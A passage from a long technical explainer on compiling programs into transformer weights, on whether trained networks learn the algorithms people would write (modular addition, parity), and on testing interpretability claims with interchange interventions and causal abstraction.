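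The two-dimensional keys also make long runs practical. An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier token, so the work at step $t$ is proportional to $t$, and a run of a million tokens takes about half a trillion comparisons per head. Each two-dimensional key is a point in a plane, and each query is a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point furthest in that direction, which always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Along the relevant stretch of the hull, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so a search can discard half of the remaining candidates at each comparison. Each search therefore takes about $\log_2 t$ comparisons, or 20 among a million tokens. The method relies on hard-max attention, since an ordinary softmax gives every earlier token some weight.

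The transformer can compute some quantities, such as the height of the stack, without a lookup. The height is the sum of all the changes so far. A head that attends equally to all entries gets their average, and multiplying that by the number of entries gives the sum. After changes of +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3, so the height is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. A compiled Sudoku solver running in the network solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes.

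The prototype's weights were compiled without gradient descent, though the post is a little confusing about this. It says the prototype "learns an interpreter", which sounds like training, but also mentions the "compilation machinery" that generated the weights. Percepta describes the code as software to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". The documentation of an independent translation, *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, lists a graph of the machine's operations, a scheduler and a part for "analytical weight construction". Tracr follows the same general route from a graph to layers to matrices.

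*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect and an AI agent rebuilt a small version of the design from the post alone. Their interpreter has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and it matched a conventional interpreter token for token on every test program. With 50,000 log entries, the fast lookup was 35 times quicker than a full scan.

### A program inside the state

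*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) returned to the looped design the following month and made it far more practical. It supports 22 instructions with only eight layers. It keeps the machine's entire state in one table of numbers, which has 155 rows and 1,024 columns in the default version. The scratchpad takes up 32 columns, data 64 and instructions 928. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and rewrites the table, so a step takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running.

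The layer count stays low because all 22 instructions share one subtraction circuit. Earlier layers use the instruction to prepare two numbers whose difference is the required result. Turkcan proved that the circuit is correct for every pair of inputs and also checked all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

| | Looped SUBLEQ machine | WebAssembly interpreter | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 9 | 7 | 8 |
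| Instruction set | 1 instruction | WebAssembly | 22 instructions |
| Where the program sits | Input positions | Prompt | Columns of the state table |
| Memory | Overwritten in place | A growing log | Overwritten in place |
| Work per instruction | One pass | Up to five tokens | One pass |

A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. Turkcan demonstrates several programs, including a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions, a playable game of Snake with 210, and a sorting routine that displays its progress.

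### What the weights leave out

Someone who could read Loom's weights perfectly would learn what each of its 22 instructions does and how the program counter moves. But the weights are the same whether Loom is sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, so reading them wouldn't show how it does either. The usual experiments on components wouldn't help much. Setting the subtraction layer's output to zero would break the Sudoku solver, the sorting routine and Snake, because all three depend on it.

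The complaint that compiled models only simulate low-level operations is true of these weights, which implement copying, subtraction and jumps and contain nothing about Sudoku.

To learn how the machine solves a Sudoku, a reader has to study the 284 instructions in the table rather than the weights. These instructions are compiled from C, so they lack the source's variable names and comments, and their form depends heavily on the machine. Before Turkcan added an instruction for writing to a computed address, the same solver took 1,085 instructions, because each such write needed a separate branch for every element of an array. The extra 801 instructions compensated for a gap in the instruction set and had nothing to do with solving Sudokus.

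Tzamos argues that running a program inside the model is more transparent than calling an outside tool, since every intermediate step appears in the output. This makes the steps visible, but a reader can follow them without knowing why they work, as with the odd sorting routine that Fung came across. Three minutes at 30,000 tokens per second produces 5.4 million tokens, and reading them all would show only what the solver did on one puzzle. Even with the adder that has three SUBLEQ instructions, the reader still has to notice that subtracting a negative number adds.

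The builder chooses whether to put the program in the weights or in the input. Tzamos points out that the same machinery could compile a particular program straight into the weights instead of reading it as tokens. A Sudoku solver compiled this way would be in the weights, as Tracr's programs are. So before anyone can extract an algorithm from a network, they have to know whether the weights contain the algorithm or only the means to follow one given in the input. In the second case, they have to explain the input as well as the weights.

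### A calculator inside a language model

The interpreters described so far are networks built only to interpret programs. *A CPU Inside an LLM*, from November 2026, adds compiled circuits to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Despite the title, its main circuit is closer to a calculator than to a processor. It adds, subtracts and multiplies integers of up to six digits, as long as a product has no more than seven digits, and the model then continues its sentence.

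The work handles normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. In a language model the rescaling factor varies more than 250-fold, so if one of a circuit's dimensions holds a 6, the original value can't be determined from that number alone. The work therefore stores a known reference number alongside each value. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and a bank of MLP units tuned to a wide range of scales recovers it.

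The circuit also needs dimensions of its own. Clearing space in Granite's existing 2,560 dimensions by removing the directions that vary least raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 14.3 to 1,743. Adding 1,140 new dimensions instead left perplexity at 14.3.

On 1,200 arithmetic problems, the circuit produced the correct digits in 99.17% of cases for Granite and 100% for Qwen. Granite's errors come from rounding and disappear when the circuit runs at higher numerical precision. On a stricter measure, whether the first whole number in the model's answer is right, the scores are 97.1% and 99.5%, compared with 15.7% and 47.3% for the unmodified models. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on 12,800 worked examples raised Granite's score from 24.7% to 42.2% and lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 61.7%, while the compiled circuits reached 96.7% and 99.7%. Scores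 on 4,392 reasoning and reading questions barely changed.

In these models the arithmetic is in the weights, and its designer can account for every step. In Granite, the arithmetic circuit occupies 1.33 million non-zero weights, equal to 0.036% of the original model's 3.66 billion. Understanding the circuit explains nothing about the rest of the model, and the two parts can clash. An early version of the Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit per token, whereas Granite normally groups up to three digits into a token. Accuracy on 60 school maths problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that went wrong, the circuit had computed the right number, but the trained part of the model misread the unfamiliar tokens.

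### A compiled network that nobody understands

So far, people have written every compiled program. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) instead compiles a trained network, a small story generator, into Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen handles the conversation and passes requests for stories to the generator.

A transformer can run a program through an interpreter. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a processor into a Qwen model and used it to run a C program that implements a story-generating language model with 260,000 parameters. The Qwen model takes about 25,000 tokens to produce each character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman instead compiled the story generator's calculations directly into 40 extra layers, which reduced this to one token per character.

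Exact arithmetic was the main obstacle, because the host's number format can represent every whole number only up to 256. They therefore trained the generator under a restriction. Each hidden neuron adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. Two MLP units compute this exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta).$$

For any whole number $z$ below $\theta$, both terms are zero. From $\theta$ upwards, the terms differ by exactly 1.

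The restriction makes the generator worse at predicting text. On the same 2,000 stories, it needs 1.145 bits per character, against 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better). Its stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. But the compilation itself is faithful. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled version produced the same text as the original generator, although Chawla and Dhiman note that these runs don't cover every possible sequence.

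The source code in this case is a list of 5.7 million whole numbers found by gradient descent. Someone who decompiled the extra layers perfectly would recover this list and the rule for combining the numbers, and could then repeat all 1.26 million operations behind each character. They still wouldn't know why those operations produce a story about a dog named Barnaby, because we can understand a compiled model only as well as we understand what was compiled. The same limit applies to QwenPU, though its learned parameters are further down. Its processor runs a C program, and the program's matrix multiplications use another 260,000 learned parameters.

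Tzamos and Turkcan could fairly reply that their goal was reliable execution, not explanation. Tzamos wanted language models to carry out long, exact computations without outside tools, and Turkcan suggests building safety-critical rules into a network so that they always run correctly. Reliable execution can also help with understanding indirectly. Tzamos says that if the compiled solver is correct, so is the transformer's execution of it. Anyone who trusts the interpreter can therefore ignore the network and study the solver's C code with the ordinary methods of software verification.

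That shortcut needs source code, which a trained network doesn't have. It is also unclear how much trained networks resemble these machines, if at all. Giannou and colleagues speculate that large language models may contain similar subroutines, but urge caution because their own design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". The developers who built a small version of Percepta's interpreter tried to train one. According to austegard.com, the trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly, but couldn't reliably add them.

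## Do trained transformers learn the programs that people would write for them?

A compiled model proves that some setting of a transformer's weights runs a given program, a property researchers call expressibility. It doesn't prove that gradient descent, starting from random weights and seeing only examples, would arrive at such a setting, which is called learnability. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that when a trained network fails at a task, the right weights may not exist, or gradient descent may be unable to reach them.

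A network can also succeed with weights quite unlike the constructed ones. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) gives a method for setting weights to run any program made of a certain kind of if-then rule. In its experiments, gradient descent ended up far from those weights, yet the trained networks could still be fairly accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input. Finding out what such a network does instead requires examining its internal computations, which researchers have done most thoroughly for addition modulo a prime number.

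### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo $p$ works like a clock, in that counting past $p - 1$ leads back to 0. With $p = 7$, for example, 4 + 5 gives 2. Most people would write this program:

```
s = a + b
if s >= p: s = s - p
```

For the task with $p = 113$, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is larger than 4. The network learned to add almost all the unseen pairs correctly, but the researchers found no step that compares the sum with 113 or subtracts 113 from it. According to their analysis, the network turns numbers into angles.

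The method is easier to follow with $p = 7$. A seventh of a full turn is 51.4°, so 4 sits at 205.7° on a circle and 5 at 257.1°. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry, where $w = 2\pi/p$:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

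For 4 and 5, these give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The two angles add up to more than a full turn, but cosine and sine repeat every full turn, so this method handles the wraparound without the `if` that the written program needs.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. It does this for several frequencies $k$, each of which multiplies all the angles by $k$ and so places the numbers around the circle in a different order. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, two frequencies give these scores:

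| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The waves peak together only at 2, so adding them widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding waves matters much more with $p = 113$, because at any single frequency the runner-up scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

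The best evidence for this account comes from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply increased the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was noise. Most of the MLP units also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity.

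For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs, which amounts to a lookup table for 30% of the inputs. It then built up the trigonometric method over the next 8,000 passes, with no visible improvement on unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose suddenly only as the network lost what it had memorised, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, or some other form of regularisation, the networks never made the jump. The same architecture and examples can therefore produce either a lookup table or a general method, depending on the training setup.

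### The clock and the pizza

The identities above require the network to multiply $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$. Attention can do this, since it multiplies values from one token by weights that depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary transformer and one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, which prevents attention from doing this multiplication. Both models, trained with $p = 59$, learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but they seemed to add in different ways.

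Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's method the clock and attributed it to the ordinary transformer. The other network, they argued, used a method they named the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle. With $p = 7$, four pairs have the sum 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1 |
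| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network only has to work out which pair of slices the midpoint is in. For that it needs absolute values, to treat opposite directions alike, and two MLP units can compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, which turns the midpoint's angle, half the sum of the two original angles, back into the full sum. The resulting score is approximately

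$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. A pizza network should therefore be less accurate for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 6, because their midpoint is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing all but one of the circles from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. At frequency 2, for instance, 3 and 6 are neighbours and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre.

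Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. The networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched only when the attention was closer to ordinary. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once. These results cover only the networks that arranged their numbers in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those for later study.

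In 2023 it therefore seemed that a small change in architecture could change the algorithm without changing any answers. Two later works revised this conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone. Similarly, each frequency in a trained network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together single one out. If so, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it does.

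In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single frequency, the inputs to the MLP formed the same flat disc in both networks, which is the pattern of midpoints that defines the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs are probably differences of degree.

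The circles and frequencies have held up well since 2023, but the account of how the network adds the angles has changed. Nanda and colleagues' interventions on the outputs mostly tested which frequencies mattered, and the clock and pizza algorithms have those in common. Their explanation of one of the most closely studied networks in the field had passed several tests but was probably wrong about a central step.

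### Why training settles on frequencies

None of this explains why gradient descent finds frequencies at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that frequencies can represent modular addition, but that doesn't mean training must discover them.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. They trained 512 hidden units with $p = 23$. Each unit starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows fastest, and by the end of training it is the only one left in that unit. Together, the units cover all 11 frequencies. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the units that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors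 cancel, much as in a majority vote.

Training on modular addition doesn't force every unit into a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proved that a unit trained alone can switch off permanently with its weights spread equally over all frequencies, and that this happens with positive probability from random starting weights. In a stronger version of the result, which Memana worked out with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, the unit stays active but memorises a single sum. These results don't contradict what He and colleagues saw in large networks, since no single unit can learn the whole addition table.

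*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### A seven-rule program that training misses

In modular addition, training finds a good method that few people would have written. For parity, people can write a good program that ordinary training doesn't find. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A simple method is to go through the string from left to right and flip a bit at every 1.

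Tracr can't express this as a loop, but *ALTA* can. It gives every layer of the transformer the same weights, so each layer is one more round of the loop, and a program can stop when a chosen variable reaches a certain value. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads that fetch variables from other positions, and a function for the MLP. In the parity program, `parity` starts out as the input bit and `done` is true only at the first position. Two heads fetch the left-hand neighbour's values, and every layer then does the following at every position:

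```
if not done and done_left:
    parity = parity_left XOR parity
    done = 1
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1 the variables change like this:

| After | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last entry of `parity` is 0, so the number of 1s is even. The answer moves one position to the right per layer.

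The compiler also avoids Tracr's large tables by translating the MLP function into if-then rules and giving each rule one hidden unit. If each position finds its neighbour by relative position ("one to the left") instead of by a numbered address, the parity program needs only seven rules and works for strings of any length, given enough layers.

*ALTA* then tested whether training would find it. Eight versions of a transformer were trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 40. They had 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions. The version with 40 layers, shared weights and relative positions has room for the seven-rule program and enough layers to run it on almost every test string, but it scored only 54% on strings longer than 20 bits, where guessing would give about 50%.

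To locate the problem, the developers also trained networks on a program's steps instead of only its answers. They ran the program, recorded its variables before and after each MLP, and trained an MLP to reproduce them. They did this for the seven-rule program, a version with absolute positions, and a one-layer program that counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd.

| Training signal | Up to 20 bits | Over 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
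|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (eight versions) | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |
| Steps of the counting program | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Steps of the sequential program, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the sequential program, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that gradient descent can learn the seven rules when the training data includes the steps. But this is weaker than learning the whole program, because the compiler supplied all the weights outside the MLP.

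The developers could predict why the other rows fail without training anything. They took each program and deleted whatever it never used on the training strings. The counting program loses its entries for totals above 20, and the version with absolute positions loses its codes for positions it never saw. Only the relative version keeps everything it needs for longer strings. The developers also linked this test to training by proving that the compiled MLP weights are a local optimum of a regularised loss if and only if every rule and every condition in a rule makes a difference somewhere in the training data. Here, a local optimum means that changing any one weight slightly makes the loss worse. Even when the compiled weights are a local optimum, training may not find them.

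The networks that were trained only on answers and used relative positions behaved much like the counting program. They could handle some longer strings, but only when the number of 1s had appeared in training. They gave the same answer to every string with more than 20 1s. This similarity in behaviour doesn't establish that they count internally. It is evidence against the idea that training favours programs with fewer rules, because the counting program needs 31 rules to cover the training data and the sequential program needs seven. Training may instead favour programs that need fewer layers.

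Results on a second task support the same conclusion. In the SCAN benchmark, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, here JUMP JUMP. The developers wrote an ALTA program that parses the command into a tree and reads off the actions. It solves every example, with up to 512 layers and fewer than 2,000 hidden units per MLP. Transformers trained on the answers fitted the training examples even with two layers in each half of the network. But they scored between 1% and 13% on four difficult test sets, and adding layers, up to 256 in each half, didn't help.

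### How general is the failure?

Parity is an unusually hard case. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that no program in C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP, can compute it. Other researchers had already built exact parity transformers by hand and found that standard training failed to reproduce them, according to *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026). That paper proposes measuring the difficulty, at least for one-layer transformers, by how much of the space of possible weights solves the task and how this volume changes as the strings get longer.

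A parity function computes whether the number of 1s at a chosen set of positions is odd or even. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent can't learn all parity functions in a reasonable number of steps, even though modest networks can compute every one of them. The result applies to gradient descent on all the data at once, not on the small random batches common in practice. It also concerns the worst case, so most parity functions might still be easy to learn.

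A different training set-up can help even with parity. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained networks that repeat the same layers, as ALTA's do, and let the number of repetitions depend on the problem. The networks were trained only on the final answer after the appropriate number of repetitions, not on the steps in between. They handled longer inputs better than the usual designs. The failures in *ALTA* are therefore evidence about ordinary training on answers, and don't rule out gradient descent finding a sequential program with a little more guidance. The training examples matter too. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that, for deciding which points in a network of links are connected, transformers learn the algorithmic solution only with the right data.

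On some tasks, ordinary training produces models that work on longer inputs than those they were trained on. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* lists counting, finding the most common item, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. All of these have short programs in a restricted version of RASP, which fits the conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks with such programs. Weiss and colleagues' trained reversal network, which has a copy of the `flip` table, is another partial success.

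A program that someone could have written is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a trained network does, but it has to be tested. The right guess helped explain how networks multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had looked for frequencies in networks trained on this task and found nearly all of them, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) started from a standard fact in number theory. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain, and each unit in the network belongs to one of them. The network had learned to multiply by adding exponents, which earlier researchers missed because they had arranged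 the numbers by size.

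## When does agreement on test cases show that the algorithm has been found?

The obvious way to test whether a trained network uses a proposed algorithm is to run both on the same inputs and compare their answers. For most tasks, these tests cover almost none of the possible inputs. There are $2^{64}$ pairs of 32-bit numbers, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to finish.

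If a transformer and the proposed algorithm give the same answer on a million randomly chosen pairs of 32-bit numbers, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about three pairs in a million. But that could still be 55 trillion pairs. For example, an adder might be wrong only when a carry has to pass from the lowest binary digit through all the others, as in 4,294,967,295 + 1. This happens for one pair in 8.6 billion, so the adder would have a 99.99% chance of passing a million random tests.

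Even when agreement is checked on every input or proved, it shows only which function a network computes, not which algorithm it uses. The clock and pizza methods, for instance, are different algorithms that would give the same sums.

### Swapping values between runs

A program also implies how the answer would change if one of its variables had a different value. A researcher can test this by changing the corresponding value inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method.

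One example is a network that adds three digits. A researcher might guess that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the activations of those neurons. The researcher then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and, partway through, overwrites the same neurons' activations with the recorded values. If the guess is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6. This test is called an interchange intervention, with 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input.

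If the neurons hold only the first digit, the network instead computes 4 + 2 + 3 and outputs 9. If later layers ignore these neurons, the answer stays at 6, even if their activations match the sum perfectly. A probe, a small model trained to read a value off the activations, would find the sum there but wouldn't show that the later layers ignore it.

The general definition covers all of a program's variables at once. An alignment gives each variable its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's values. It may leave some neurons out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition that the two must satisfy. In slightly simplified notation, it is

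$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(P_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $N_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$, $P_{\omega(i)}$ is the program under the corresponding intervention, and $\tau$ maps the network's state to the program's. If the equation holds for every intervention that has a counterpart in the program, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers usually report a score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable $k$, let $P_{k \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the program's output on the base $b$ when $k$ takes the value it has on the source $s$, and let $N_{k \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output after the matching swap. If $X$ is the set of inputs, then

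$$\mathrm{IIA}_k = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[P_{k \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{k \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For three digits there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million swaps. With larger sets of inputs, researchers try a random sample of swaps, which brings back the problem of rare exceptions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Behavioural testing is thus the special case in which the swap changes nothing.

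In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The labels came from a program that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of a difficult test set right, while one with an older recurrent design got 46%. They found part of the program's structure in the BERT model and none of it in the recurrent one.

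### A test small enough to do by hand

XOR, the operation in the parity program that tests whether two bits differ, can be built from simpler ones:

```
m1  = a OR b
m2  = a AND b
out = m1 AND NOT m2
```

On the input (0,1), `m1` is 1 and `m2` is 0, so the output is 1. On (1,1), `m2` is 1. Copying that value into the run on (0,1) gives 1 AND NOT 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0.

A rival program gives the same four answers:

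```
n1  = a AND NOT b
n2  = NOT a AND b
out = n1 OR n2
```

Suppose a network runs the rival program, and a researcher mistakes the neurons that hold `n2` for the ones that hold `m2`. The swap above won't expose the mistake, because `n2` is 0 on (1,1), and copying it into the run on (0,1) also changes the output to 0. A swap with (1,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source does expose it, because the first program predicts 1 and the network outputs 0. The table lists all 16 swaps, with the prediction for `m2` before the slash, the result of swapping `n2` after it, and disagreements in bold.

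| Base | Source (0,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | **0 / 1** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (0,1) | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **0 / 1** |
| (1,1) | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 |

The two always agree on the unaltered runs, which lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Over all 16 swaps they agree ten times, so the wrong guess gets an IIA of 62.5%. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish programs that behaviour alone can't, provided the researcher tries enough swaps. The score also sounds better than it is, since the network doesn't run the guessed program.

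### Many explanations with perfect scores

In this example the researcher had only one place to look, but in a trained network somebody has to search for the neurons that hold each variable and decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations pass the tests when the search is thorough. They trained a network on XOR that had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could try practically every possibility.

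They searched in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that computes XOR perfectly on its own, which gave 85 circuits. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, so that every neuron's label fitted the labels of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543. Second, they started from two candidate programs and looked for neurons that matched the programs' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each program.

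A second XOR network of the same size helps explain why there are so many labellings. The activation of one of its neurons is highest for (0,0), lower for (0,1) and (1,0), and lowest for (1,1). If the boundary between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, the neuron computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If the boundary is at 0.321, the same neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both boundaries are consistent with the data, and each leads to further choices in the next layer. One circuit in this network had 24 labellings.

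These labellings overstate the ambiguity somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues didn't test them with swaps. When they did use swaps on the second network, only four of 56 formulas for XOR got a perfect score. One of the four is the program with `m1` and `m2`. Another is the same formula rewritten with a standard rule of logic (De Morgan's law), and the other two contain a redundant step. Most programmers would call these four formulas one algorithm. The rival program with `n1` and `n2` isn't among them. The swaps didn't fully determine the algorithm's location, since two different neurons in the first hidden layer served equally well as `a OR b`.

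Larger networks had even more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

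Repeating a search can show whether it always finds the same circuit, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated searches on five models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. They ran three searches for each combination of model and token group, which gave 75 circuits.

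Further tests suggested that the models copy rare and common words by the same method, even though the circuits differed in structure from band to band. Connections found with one band also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also left the behaviour intact. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two mechanisms, depending on a cue in the prompt, and the tests distinguished them.

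A network with redundant connections contains many subsets that work on their own, so finding several circuits is weak evidence of several algorithms. For the same reason, a search that returns one circuit hasn't shown that it is the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" among the common gaps between evidence and claims in this field.

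### A map that does the computing itself

So far, each variable has had its own group of neurons, but a trained network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. The method rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between runs, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent finds the rotation for which the effects of these swaps best match the program.

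Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if it can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable. Text meets this condition, because every text is a finite string of symbols.
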